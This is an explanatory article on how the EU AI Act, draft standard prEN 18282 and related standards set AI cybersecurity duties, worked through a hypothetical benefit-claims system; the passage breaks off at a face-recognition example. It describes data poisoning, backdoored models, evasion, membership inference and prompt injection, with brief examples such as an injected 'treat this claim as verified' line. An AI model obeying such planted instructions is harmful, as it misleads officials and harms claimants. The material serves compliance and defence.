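# How AI security standards scale cybersecurity controls to intended purpose, foreseeable misuse and the state of the art

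## The legal duty to secure AI systems and the standards behind it

AI security standards set out how the organisations that build and run AI systems should protect them against attack. Most call for safeguards that depend on what the system is for, where it runs, how people are likely to misuse it, and what defenders can currently achieve. This makes the standards flexible, but it also makes it hard to tell when an organisation has done enough.

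The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) gives such standards legal weight in the European Union. It bans a few practices, places light duties or none on most AI systems, and sets its strictest requirements for *high-risk AI systems*. These systems may be marketed in the Union only if they meet those requirements, which include cybersecurity.

A system can be high-risk because it is a product regulated under the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because it serves one of the sensitive uses in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and certain systems that control access to essential public services as examples of high-risk uses.

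The Act divides responsibility mainly between the *provider*, which bears most of the security duty, and the *deployer*. The provider develops the system, or has someone develop it, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority, except for private purposes.

### A system that reads benefit claims

Suppose a public authority pays a disability benefit. Claimants upload medical letters, bank statements and a form with a free-text box. An AI system reads these documents with a language model, compares each claim with what it learned from several years of past cases, and flags some claims as doubtful. An official checks every flagged claim by hand. The others go on to payment after only routine checks.

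A software company built the system and sells it under its own name, so the company is the provider and the authority is the deployer. If the authority had commissioned the system and put it into service under its own name, it would be both provider and deployer.

This system is very likely high-risk, since Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for public assistance. The Act has an exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk, but it never applies to systems that profile people. Predicting from someone's file whether their claim is suspect looks a lot like profiling, so the exception probably doesn't apply here, even if the tool only sorts files for a human.

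Several kinds of people might want to attack the system: a dishonest claimant to avoid being flagged, someone with a grudge to get other people's claims flagged, and a thief to steal the health and income records in the past cases.

### What the law requires

The duty to secure such a system sits in Article 15, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 15 Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a law firm's online edition, reproduces together with the matching recitals. (Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. They guide its interpretation but do not themselves bind anyone.)

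Article 15(1) requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Under Recital 74, providers should judge that level by the system's "intended purpose", which is roughly the use the provider specifies, and by "the generally acknowledged state of the art". Article 8(1) applies the same two criteria to all the requirements for high-risk systems.

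Article 15(5) sets three cybersecurity requirements. High-risk systems must be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions that secure them must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". For weaknesses specific to AI, these solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

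Almost every operative term here is relative, and the article does not give providers a list of things to install. "Appropriate" appears in the second and third sentences. Recital 76 uses it twice more, calling for "a level of cybersecurity appropriate to the risks" and for attention, "as appropriate", to the underlying computer infrastructure.

Unlike the other requirements, the first sentence of Article 15(5) has no qualifier. Read literally, it requires a system that attackers never manage to subvert, which no provider can deliver. The more sensible reading is that "appropriate" in Article 15(1) also applies here, so that the resilience required is a matter of degree. No court has settled the point because the duty does not apply yet.

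Article 15 also has weaker measurement rules for cybersecurity than for accuracy and robustness. The Commission must encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, and providers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, but neither rule mentions cybersecurity. So the law sets no figure for how secure a system must be and does not require providers to publish one.

### The attacks the law has in mind

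The AI Act explains each attack type it names in only a few words. The draft European standard prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence – Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), defines them more fully.

In *data poisoning*, an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from. A fraud ring could file hundreds of small, honest claims on one doctor's letterhead so that the next version of the claims system learns to treat that letterhead as a sign of a valid claim. The ring could then file false claims on it. The Act mentions only the training data set, but the draft's definition also includes data that a system retrieves or consults while running.

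*Model poisoning* is tampering with a model, or with the process or ready-made components used to build it. For example, the software company might download a free document-reading model in which a stranger has planted a backdoor, so that any letter with a certain watermark passes as genuine.

In an *evasion* attack, the attacker crafts an input that a model in use gets wrong, without changing the model itself. The classic tool is an *adversarial example*, an input with a small alteration that produces a very different result. A claimant might add noise, too faint for an official to see, to the scan of a bank statement so that the system misreads the balance.

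*Confidentiality attacks* extract information that the system should not reveal, such as its training data, parameters or hidden instructions. For example, someone with access to the claims system could submit many variants of a neighbour's file, compare the scores, and work out that the neighbour's case was in the training data and therefore that the neighbour once claimed a disability benefit. This is called membership inference.

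*Model flaws* are weaknesses rather than attacks. The draft's definition covers deficiencies in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation, and according to an accompanying note, they exist whether or not anyone attacks. For example, if the claims system reads only the first ten pages of each upload, a claimant who finds out can put a payslip that undermines the claim on page eleven.

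Another attack is *prompt injection*, which Article 15(5) does not name. The attacker puts instructions in the model's input to make the model act against its intended use. The draft distinguishes two forms. In direct prompt injection, the attacker gives the instruction to the system openly, as when a claimant types "treat this claim as verified" into the free-text box. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instruction in material that the system processes later, for instance as white text on the white background of a medical letter.

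Prompt injection fits fairly comfortably under the Act's description of inputs designed to make a model err. Even if it did not, the list of solutions in Article 15(5) is not exhaustive, and the paragraph's first sentence would still cover an outsider who alters the system's outputs this way. The draft standard's treatment of prompt injection looks thin, though. Each of the five problems from the Act gets its own set of sub-clauses on preventing, detecting, responding, resolving and controlling, while threats to generative AI, the kind of model that prompt injection mainly affects, share one clause of about a page with no sub-clauses. A provider of a system like the claims example, which reads whatever strangers upload, would most want to see that clause expanded.

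### Where AI security stops and ordinary security starts

All of these attacks target the training data, the model or the way the system processes inputs, which set an AI system apart from other software. Many attacks on AI systems target none of these. For example, a thief could steal an official's password and delete the flag from a claim. The authority would lose control of the outcome even though the model had worked correctly.

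prEN 18282 defines this second category, *conventional cybersecurity*, as cybersecurity that is not AI-specific, and excludes it from its scope. The two categories are not always easy to separate. For example, the draft defines an attack in which malicious code hidden in a model file runs when somebody loads the file, much as a malicious email attachment can run code when somebody opens it.

The legal duty is broader than prEN 18282. Under Recital 76, providers should take account of attacks on both AI-specific assets and the underlying infrastructure. A provider could therefore follow every clause of the standard and still fall short of Article 15(5) because its database was open to the internet.

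Much of the conventional side falls to another law, the Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/2847), which sets cybersecurity requirements for *products with digital elements*, meaning hardware and software that companies sell in the Union. Its Article 12 connects the two. If a high-risk AI system and its manufacturer's processes meet the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 as well, to the extent that the manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity demonstrates this. (The declaration is the signed document in which a manufacturer takes responsibility for compliance.)

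The link between the two acts spares manufacturers a second round of paperwork, but they still have to address attacks specific to AI. Under Recital 77 of the AI Act, the risk assessment required by the Cyber Resilience Act should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks, and risks to fundamental rights where relevant. The link covers only what the declaration demonstrates, so a company that secures its servers and update process but ignores those attacks has not shown that it meets the AI-specific part of the duty.

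Until 2026, the rule appeared only in the Cyber Resilience Act and in the AI Act's recitals. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added it to the AI Act as Article 42(3). The addition was meant to make the rule more visible without changing how the two laws interact. The wording of Article 15 did not change.

The company in the claims example can probably use the shortcut because it sells software, but an authority that built the same system for its own offices could not, because it would be placing nothing on the market. It would have to show compliance with Article 15 directly. The standards supporting the Cyber Resilience Act are also very new. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the first of them to 18 November 2026.

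### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

A law that requires "appropriate" security leaves the technical details to be set elsewhere. In EU product law, legislators normally state the requirements in general terms, and the Commission asks the European standards organisations to write *harmonised standards* that turn them into technical specifications. For AI, those organisations are CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and electrotechnical standardisation. Their members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 countries, including some outside the EU.

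A standard published by CEN and CENELEC gains special legal effect only when the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the Union's legal gazette. From then on, a provider who follows the standard has a *presumption of conformity*, meaning the law assumes that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but a provider who proves compliance another way has to build the whole argument from scratch. The presumption is therefore valuable for a duty as loosely worded as the one in Article 15(5).

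In its revised request for AI standards, the European Commission restates the rule that the presumption extends only to requirements covered by the cited standards, or the cited parts of them. Since prEN 18282 leaves out conventional cybersecurity, citing it could not create a presumption for that part of the duty.

EN 18286, on the quality management systems of AI providers, is the only AI standard to have completed the whole process so far. It was the first standard that CEN and CENELEC published in support of the Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The tracker Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October, following Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The standard covers how a provider organises itself, so a company can have an exemplary quality management system and still have a model that any claimant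 can fool.

### The draft standard on AI cybersecurity

prEN 18282 goes back to a Commission request of May 2023, known as M/593, for standards on high-risk AI. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, recounts what followed. CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline, April 2025. The Commission updated the request in June 2025, as M/613, and moved the deadline to August. They missed that as well.

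Working group 5, which handles cybersecurity in the two organisations' joint technical committee on AI (JTC 21), is responsible for the work. Its draft is about 55 pages long. The provider first describes the system's circumstances, then works through vulnerabilities, threats and risks, chooses measures, and completes the testing and documentation. The drafters wrote it for high-risk systems, though others may use it too.

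In ordinary security work, a *control* is any technical or organisational safeguard. prEN 18282 calls such a safeguard a "measure" and uses "control" only for measures that limit the consequences of an attack.

The drafters say in the introduction that they want an appropriate level of cybersecurity and resilience, "taking into account the intended purpose, operational context and foreseeable misuse". This applies "appropriate" to resilience as well as cybersecurity, which is the sensible reading of the Act's unqualified first sentence. They also state that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risk and that their aim is proportionate mitigation in line with the state of the art.

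The draft leaves with the provider a good part of the judgement that the Act leaves there. Its scope clause offers "objective criteria" for deciding whether a given solution adequately achieves its goal, which seem to be what Article 15 lacks. But one of its guiding principles lets a provider who finds a technique "not reasonably attainable" use another measure instead, with a justification in the technical documentation. Some such exception was probably unavoidable, given how uneven AI defences are.

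The text is still a draft, and its cover carries a warning that readers should not refer to it as a European Standard. CEN and CENELEC opened the *enquiry*, the stage at which national members comment and vote, on 7 May 2026. The German public comment period ran until 15 July, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the listing from DIN, the German standards body. No result appears to have been announced by early December 2026. In October the Parliament's researchers still counted every AI Act standard except EN 18286 as under development.

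The enquiry may matter more than usual because AI standards could skip the formal vote on a revised text that normally follows it. CEN and CENELEC decided to allow this if the enquiry goes well, an exceptional measure to make up for delays, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The drafters would then deal with the comments in the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, the first standard that providers use could look much like the May draft, including its thin clause on generative AI. The openness of the wider process is also in question. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports a request from late November for the Commission to make that process more transparent.

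A catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's draft, prEN 18282, lists publication for 12 January 2027. The draft reached the enquiry stage more than eight months after the August 2025 due date in the same entry, so the publication date may also slip. But EN 18286 took about eight or nine months from the start of its enquiry to adoption, and at a similar pace prEN 18282 would be adopted in roughly January 2027. If the Commission then took three months to cite it, as it did with EN 18286, the presumption of conformity would be available from about April 2027. This estimate is based on a single case, and the Commission could also decline to cite the standard or cite only part of it.

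### When the duties start to apply

The high-risk requirements, including Article 15, were due to take effect from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which the European Union adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them, and its recitals cite the late standards as one reason. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where existing product laws protect people equally well, and for those products it may limit particular AI Act requirements, including those of Article 15.

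If a provider put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. This exemption covers the type and model, so a company that sells one unit before the date can go on selling identical ones afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

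In the claims example, when the security duty begins to apply depends on when the company first sells the system. If the first sale is in January 2028, the company must meet Article 15 from the start. If it is in November 2027 and the design stays the same, the company and the authority have until August 2030. For nearly three years, the system could read strangers' documents without being subject to the Act's security duty. A significant redesign during that time would end the grace period early. It is less clear whether retraining the model every year on new cases counts as a significant redesign, and the amended article contains no test for this.

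The new dates do not move if prEN 18282 is late again. The company would then have to work out for itself what "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" means, and defend its answer without any presumption in its favour.

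## From risk to controls: the steps a provider follows

The company in the claims example has to know what counts as a risk before it can decide what is "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". prEN 18282 defines risk in two ways, and the same attack can look serious under one definition and minor under the other.

### Two definitions of risk

The draft takes its general definition of risk from the AI Act, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The harm here is to people. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft standard prEN 18228 on how AI providers manage risk in general, covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and excludes "risk faced by organizations" from its scope. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or interference with their fundamental rights. Damage to property counts only when it can lead to one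 of these. The interference condition is easy to meet, since reading someone's personal information without consent interferes with their privacy even if they suffer no loss from it.

The second definition, *cybersecurity risk for AI systems*, concerns "loss or disruption caused by an incident". An incident is an event that compromises, or could compromise, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system or its assets. The risk combines the size of the loss or disruption with the probability of the incident. CEN-CENELEC adapted this definition from the Cyber Resilience Act and added a note linking this risk to threats that "cause harm to an organization".

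The note comes from ISO/IEC 27000, the vocabulary for a family of international standards on how organisations protect their information. It fits a little awkwardly because it takes an organisation's view of risk, while the definition the drafters attached it to comes from product law. Fraunhofer SIT (2025), a German research institute, points out that the Cyber Resilience Act looks at the risks of a product, whereas ISO/IEC 27001 protects an organisation's own assets.

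The difference matters when the company compares attacks. A dishonest official might query the claims system thousands of times and train a copy of the model on its answers. The company would lose exclusive use of a model it spent years building, which is a serious cybersecurity risk. But no claimant would lose a payment, so the theft alone would barely count as a risk under the AI Act's definition. It would count if the thief used the copy to rehearse evasion attacks or extract details about past claimants.

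Suppose someone with a grudge against a clinic files a few hundred bogus claims on its letterhead. Officials reject them, and the next version of the model learns to treat the letterhead as a warning sign. The clinic's real patients then wait weeks longer for money they live on, which could harm them severely. The attack counts as an incident because it damages the model's integrity, but the company and the authority might hardly notice it. The servers keep running, no data leaks, and the only extra work is checking some claims by hand.

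Plain fraud is harder to classify. If a fraud ring poisons the model to get false claims paid, the authority loses public money, which is closest to property damage. A risk process that considers only harm to people could therefore give a low score to the most obvious attack on a benefits system. The company would still have to address it, because Article 15(5) requires resilience against outsiders who alter a system's outputs, regardless of who bears the loss.

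prEN 18282 includes both definitions of risk without ranking them. It addresses the difference only in a note that other EU laws define risk slightly differently. A careful provider would probably estimate risk under both definitions and record who each attack would harm.

### The sequence of steps in prEN 18282

The free sample of CEN-CENELEC's draft contains the contents list, the introduction and many of the definitions, but not the requirements in clauses 5 to 12. Those are in the paid version, which starts at 149.80 euros in the German listing. The public headings show the steps and their order, but not what a provider must do at each one. The claims company's actions at each step below are illustrations, not the draft's wording.

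**Clause 5** sets up a cybersecurity framework for the system. Its headings cover how threats, vulnerabilities and measures relate, which outcomes the provider must reach, and how to document the framework. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat could exploit. The provider would start from the system's design and intended purpose and produce a plan for the remaining steps.

**Clause 6** covers the relevant circumstances. The company would start with what it knows about the authority's operations: who uploads documents, who sees the scores and what other systems connect to this one. It would then describe the setting and list the assets to protect, such as the past cases, the model's parameters, its hidden instructions and the process for retraining it. An annex of about two pages covers AI-specific assets and is *normative*, meaning that it binds anyone who claims to follow the standard,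 whereas the draft's *informative* annexes only explain or advise.

**Clause 7** covers AI-specific vulnerabilities. For each asset, the company would identify what makes it easy to attack. For instance, retraining uses whatever claimants have filed, and the language model can't reliably distinguish the text of a medical letter from an instruction hidden in it. CEN-CENELEC uses the term *operational vulnerability* for a weakness in a system's environment, configuration or use, which would include an authority letting every temporary worker query the scores.

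**Clause 8** matches these weaknesses with threats. For example, if retraining takes in whatever claimants have filed, a fraud ring could file hundreds of claims to influence the next version. Clauses 7 and 8 each have a sub-clause that links the two lists to each other and to the measures, so a provider would probably go back and forth between them. A threat that matches no listed weakness may mean that the provider has missed a weakness.

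Under **Clause 9**, the provider goes through the list of possible attacks and decides which risks to treat and which to accept. The company might accept the risk of model theft if only forty officials can query the system and claimants never see a score. It could less easily accept the risk of poisoning, because anyone can file a claim.

This clause takes up about one page of the draft, compared with about twelve for the measures in clause 10. That is very little, because the scale of everything afterwards depends on this step, and a provider would have to reconcile the two definitions of risk here. The drafters may have kept it short because they expect most of that work to happen under prEN 18228.

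Under Clause 10, the provider takes the risks it has decided to treat, chooses measures against each attack, and puts them in place.

**Clause 11** covers testing those safeguards. It has separate headings for resistance to poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality, and exploitation of the model or algorithm, and another for combined tests and *red-teaming*, in which testers play the attacker. One sub-clause covers what testers assume the attacker knows, which can change the result a great deal. For example, a fraud ring that knows how the company screens its training data will file different claims from one that doesn't. Another sub-clause covers life-cycle triggers, presumably events such as retraining that call for new tests. The company compares the test results with acceptance criteria, and a failed test would send it back to clause 10. Prompt injection has no heading of its own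 here either, though the adversarial tests may cover it.

**Clause 12** covers documentation. It has a sub-clause for the output of each earlier step (circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, and measures with their tests) and one for the instructions for use. The instructions matter most to the authority because they are meant for the deployer. If the company's design relies on officials to check some unflagged claims, the company has to tell them so, because it can't check those claims itself.

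### Five kinds of safeguard against one attack

prEN 18282 treats the AI Act's five verbs, "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for", as five separate kinds of measure. The free sample defines "detect" and "control" but ends before the definitions of the other three. Those verbs have fairly clear ordinary meanings in security work.

Take the fraud ring that uses honest claims to teach the model to trust one doctor's letterhead.

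To *prevent* the attack, the company has to keep the ring's claims from shaping the model. It could remove letterheads before training, or cap the share of training cases that any one doctor can contribute. Having officials verify every case before it enters the training data wouldn't work, because the claims are genuine and would pass.

CEN-CENELEC defines *detect* as identifying that an attack is occurring or that someone has attempted one. According to the notes, detection relies on monitoring, characteristics of the data, or deviations from expected operation, and can happen during training, deployment or operation. The company could look for doctors whose claims suddenly multiply. It could also test each new version of the model with the same claim on fifty different letterheads and check whether the score changes.

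Broad monitoring would probably miss this attack. AI News reports that ETSI EN 304 223, a separate European baseline standard for AI security, requires operators to analyse their logs for "data drift" or gradual changes in behaviour that could indicate a breach. The rule is sensible, but a few hundred claims among several years of cases would hardly change the overall figures. The letterhead test works better because it targets one particular attack, but that also means it would miss a ring that used an unusual phrase instead.

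To *respond* is to act once the company suspects an attack. The company could cancel the next retraining, go back to the last version from before the suspicious claims, and ask the authority to check every claim from that doctor by hand. These steps stop the losses from growing while people investigate, but they don't repair the model.

To *resolve* the attack, the company removes its cause by deleting the ring's cases from the training data and retraining the model. It then repeats the letterhead test to confirm that the effect has gone. If the system also looks up past cases while it runs, the company has to delete the ring's cases from the records it searches too, which is quicker because it needs no retraining.

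*Control*, in the draft's narrow sense, means keeping the system running at an acceptable level of risk despite attacks. For example, officials could check a random sample of unflagged claims by hand, and a second official could approve any large payment. These routines would be in place before anyone suspected an attack, and they would limit the damage from poisoning that nobody detected.

They would also help against evasion and prompt injection because they do not depend on how the attack works, which makes them valuable where prevention is unreliable. But the authority has to run them and pay for them, and an authority that bought the system to save staff time may not maintain them.

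### How security risks enter the general risk process

prEN 18282 is not a complete risk-management system. Its introduction describes it as a source of methods for identifying AI-specific circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks, which providers can then consider within the overall risk process for the system. prEN 18228 sets out that overall process. The provider defines criteria for acceptable risk, analyses and evaluates the risks, tests the system, controls the risks, judges what remains, and goes on collecting information after the system is on the market.

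The concept of a *hazard*, a potential source of harm, connects the two drafts. In the notes to the definition, CEN-CENELEC states that cyber threats and vulnerabilities can cause a hazard, and that a cyber threat can itself be one. A provider can therefore bring a finding from the security work into the general process as a hazard or a cause of one.

In the clinic example, the threat is someone who poisons the training data. The hazard is a model that gives the clinic's letters too little weight. The *hazardous situation*, in which people are exposed to the hazard, begins when the authority runs that model on claims from the clinic's patients. The harm occurs when a patient goes without money because a claim was wrongly delayed or refused.

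Under prEN 18228, the probability of harm takes into account people's exposure to the situation and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. An official checks every flagged claim by hand, so a poisoned model might cause many false flags but few wrongful refusals. How far the company can lower its risk estimate because of these checks depends on how quickly and carefully the officials work. If the backlog is three months long, the delay itself harms claimants.

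The general process also has a *hierarchy of risk control*. In product safety, such a hierarchy usually ranks removing a hazard through design first, then protective measures, then warnings and instructions. The five kinds of safeguard in prEN 18282 follow the course of an attack and are not ranked. A provider needs both the hierarchy and the five kinds of safeguard. In the hierarchy, removing letterheads before training would rank high because it is a design change, while a paragraph warning officials about certain letterheads would rank low.

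A security measure can also harm people, which is another reason to bring the findings together. If the company caps the number of training cases per doctor, the model learns less about patients whose rare disease only one specialist treats, and it may flag them more often. Someone who looked only at attacks would count the cap as an improvement.

Some security risks fall outside prEN 18228. One is model theft that hurts only the model's owner, because nobody suffers harm as that draft defines it. prEN 18282 does cover this risk, since its definitions include model theft among confidentiality attacks. The company has a commercial reason to guard its model in any case. But a regulator assessing whether the protection is "appropriate to the risks" may care mostly about what a thief could do to claimants with the copy.

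The formal connection between the two drafts is loose. Standards make other documents binding through *normative references*. prEN 18282 has none, and prEN 18228 has only one, to a draft on logging, transparency and human oversight. The two drafts are connected through introductions, notes and a sub-clause in clause 9 of prEN 18282, whose heading includes "linkage to AI system risk control measures". A provider could apparently follow prEN 18282 with a risk process other than the one in prEN 18228.

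CEN and CENELEC are preparing a technical report, *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, that explains how the AI Act standards relate to each other. It will contain no requirements or guidance and will not lead to a presumption of conformity, so it can help readers navigate the standards but can't strengthen the connection between them.

### The parallel steps for software products

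The company also sells software, so it must do a second risk assessment. Article 13(2) of the Cyber Resilience Act, quoted in Fischer's *First steps towards CRA conformity*, requires manufacturers to assess a product's cybersecurity risks and take the outcome into account from planning through to maintenance. Fischer gives 11 December 2027 as the date from which manufacturers must declare conformity. That is nine days after the AI Act's requirements start to apply to systems like this one.

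EN 40000-1-2, published on 18 November 2026, supports this duty. The European Commission expects it to clarify for businesses what a risk-based approach means in practice. In the October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2025), "risk-based" means that a manufacturer bases its measures on risks it has identified and keeps them proportionate to those risks, considering both the size of the loss or disruption and its likelihood. A measure may reduce the likelihood, the impact or both, and it can be non-technical, such as a restriction on where people may use the product. The published text may differ from this draft.

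This explanation is in an informative clause, so only the steps that follow it are binding. The manufacturer describes the product's context, sets criteria for accepting risk, assesses the risks, treats them, communicates the remaining risks, and keeps the assessment under review. To assess the risks, the manufacturer identifies assets and security objectives, then identifies threats, and then estimates and evaluates the risks.

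The table shows where the main tasks fall in the three documents, by clause number.

| Task | prEN 18282 | EN 40000-1-2 (2025 draft) | prEN 18228 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the system and its setting | 6 | 6.2 | 6.2.1–6.2.3 |
| Set criteria for acceptable risk | 9.3 (risk acceptance) | 6.3 | 4.4 |
| Find what could go wrong | 7, 8 | 6.4.2–6.4.3 | 6.2.4 |
| Estimate and judge the risks | 9 | 6.4.4–6.4.5 | 6.3, 7 |
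| Choose safeguards | 10 | 6.5 | 9 |
| Test | 11 | 7.6 | 8 |
| Record or communicate results | 12 | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Monitor after release | no main clause | 6.7, 7.9 | 12 |

One difference between the standards is when they address risk acceptance. In EN 40000-1-2 and prEN 18228, the acceptance criteria come before the assessment, which makes it harder to adjust them to fit the results. prEN 18282 addresses acceptance only after the provider has listed its vulnerabilities and threats. A company that also follows prEN 18228 would already have its criteria by then, but one that used prEN 18282 alone might be tempted to write them to suit what it had found.

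EN 40000-1-2 also looks easier to audit. In the 2025 draft, each step has its own input, requirement, output and assessment criteria. *Deep Dive Session Security Controls* (D'Amato, 2026) describes it as a process standard, meaning that manufacturers use the documents from each step to show they have followed it. D'Amato is rapporteur for its companion, EN 40000-1-4, a catalogue of security controls from which manufacturers will select based on their risk assessment. The catalogue is due in October 2027. Until then, manufacturers have a general procedure for assessing risk but no matching general list of safeguards, whereas prEN 18282 contains a procedure and safeguards in one document.

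The company could probably list its assets and threats once and use the list under both laws, but it would have to estimate the consequences separately. Under the AI Act, it would need to consider how a wrongful flag affects the clinic's patients, which an assessment that counted only lost revenue and downtime would miss.

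## Intended purpose and operational context

The delays to the clinic's patients count in the company's risk assessment because of the system's intended purpose. If a hospital used the same model to index the same letters for its archive, an attacker could still poison the model, but that wouldn't make anyone wait longer for money.

Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use the provider intends for it, including "the specific context and conditions of use". The provider specifies this purpose in its instructions for use, promotional or sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Promotional material, such as a slide shown at a trade fair, can therefore help determine how well the provider must protect the system.

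The authority won't see all of these documents. In a note to the same definition in prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC distinguishes the technical documentation from the documentation that accompanies a product. Suppose the company wrote in its technical file that the system suits only claims below 5,000 euros, but left this out of the instructions. The authority might then run it on every claim, unaware that nobody had assessed it for larger ones.

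The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) come closest to an official reading of the definition. The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July 2026, and the final version may differ. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. They mainly concern whether a system is high-risk, but the Commission notes that a system's intended purpose also matters when regulators assess compliance with the high-risk requirements.

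The European Commission's draft removes most of the doubt about the claims example. One of its examples is a system that looks for signs of fraud in applications for benefits such as sickness pay and flags some for an official to investigate. The Commission counts it as high-risk because a flag can lead to further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. A provider cannot take such a system out of the high-risk category just by requiring a human check.

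### How purpose shapes the security work

Once the provider knows the system's purpose, it can work out which assets matter, who might attack them and who would be harmed. The table compares four systems that could all read the same claimants' letters. The classifications come from examples in the Commission's draft, while the last two columns are illustrative.

| Purpose | Classification | What an attacker might want | Likely harm |
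|---|---|---|---|
| Flag doubtful claims | High-risk | To keep a false claim unflagged, or get someone else's flagged | Lost public money, or late payment to honest claimants |
| Summarise medical reports for the official who decides | Listed use, but exempt | A summary that omits or invents a diagnosis | A wrong decision, if the official relies on the summary |
| Translate applications | Listed use, but exempt | A translation that changes a date or an amount | A wrong decision, if nobody checks the original |
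| Suggest which official should handle a claim | Outside the listed uses | A place in the queue of a lenient official | Mostly delay |

The assets also change. A translation tool doesn't need the past cases that the flagging system learns from, so an attacker who broke in would find only the documents being translated at the time.

The Commission exempts the summarising tool because it only summarises, and because the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. But a claimant could hide an instruction in a medical letter telling the model to leave out an inconvenient finding. An official who reads the full report will notice the omission, but one with sixty files to clear may read only the summary. The attack then works about as well as it would on the flagging system, even though Article 15 does not apply to the summarising tool. The classification depends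 on how far a decision is meant to rest on the system, not on how easily a stranger can tamper with it.

### Circumstances and environment

Two authorities could buy the claims system for the same purpose and run it differently. One might have forty trained officials on a closed network, and the other several hundred temporary workers who log in from home. CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18282 uses two terms for such differences.

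The *environment* is the "sum of all structural and long-term factors" that influence the system's cybersecurity, whether physical, digital or organisational. According to a note, it is the "asset landscape" that needs protection. *Circumstances* are "situational, short-term" conditions, inside or outside the system, that enable or shape risk at a particular time.

In the claims example, the environment includes the public upload page, the archive of past cases, the yearly retraining, and the rule that an official checks every flag. Circumstances might include a change in the law that triples claims in March, a strike by the officials who check flags, or a newly published trick for hiding text in PDF files.

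The company can design the system for its operating environment before selling it. It can decide in advance what should happen when the backlog passes a certain length, even though it can't predict the strike. For instance, the authority could hold large unflagged payments until someone has looked at them.

prEN 18282 doesn't keep to its own distinction, though. Its introduction lists the system's scale, its architecture and "the real-world environment" among the relevant circumstances, and none of these is short-term. Clause 6 also counts operational context and assets as relevant circumstances, and these mostly last for years. Article 15(5) of the AI Act sets no time limit on "relevant circumstances" either. A provider who applied the draft's definition literally could document the strike and leave out the public upload page. That can't be the intent, so the broad meaning is safer to follow.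 An annex gives examples of "circumstances, context and environment", but it is informative and could not override the definition.

### Foreseeable use and the smart door lock

The Cyber Resilience Act pairs intended purpose with *reasonably foreseeable use*, which is use likely to result from predictable human behaviour or from technical operations and interactions, even if it differs from the manufacturer's stated purpose. The AI Act's counterpart is reasonably foreseeable *misuse*, which by definition lies outside the intended purpose.

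In its 2025 draft of EN 40000-1-2, CEN-CENELEC uses a smart door lock to illustrate intended purpose and foreseeable use under the Cyber Resilience Act. The lock is intended to control entry to homes and offices through a smartphone app and digital keys. The draft gives three foreseeable uses: people share their access credentials informally, tenants connect the lock to another company's home automation system, and someone installs it in harsher conditions than the manufacturer intended.

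Each use in this example changes what the manufacturer has to protect, even though none is an attack. If people share credentials, the owner needs a way to cancel one person's access without locking out everyone else. If tenants connect the lock to a home automation system, a weakness in a cheap voice assistant could let an attacker open the front door.

The same draft also covers the product's *operational environment*, which includes the networks it joins, the larger system it becomes part of and its physical surroundings. These conditions affect the likelihood and impact of an incident, and they may include existing safeguards. For example, a manufacturer needs to build less protection into a lock used inside a guarded office building than into one used on a street door, provided it can rely on the guard.

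Officials using the claims system might similarly share a login in the busy season, the authority might connect the scores to its payment software, and a housing office might borrow the system for rent subsidies. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the company can list all three as foreseeable uses. Under the AI Act, it first has to decide whether each one falls within the intended purpose. Connecting the payment software may be normal use, but the housing office has probably gone beyond that purpose. The Cyber Resilience Act's pair of terms is easier to work with because it covers ordinary but unplanned behaviour without anyone having to call it misuse.

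### One face-recognition model, several purposes

Suppose a company trains a face-recognition model and sells it to a phone maker and a border agency. The phone compares its owner's face with a stored template. This is *biometric verification*, which only confirms that people are who they claim to be. The European Commission places it outside the high-risk category for remote biometric identification.

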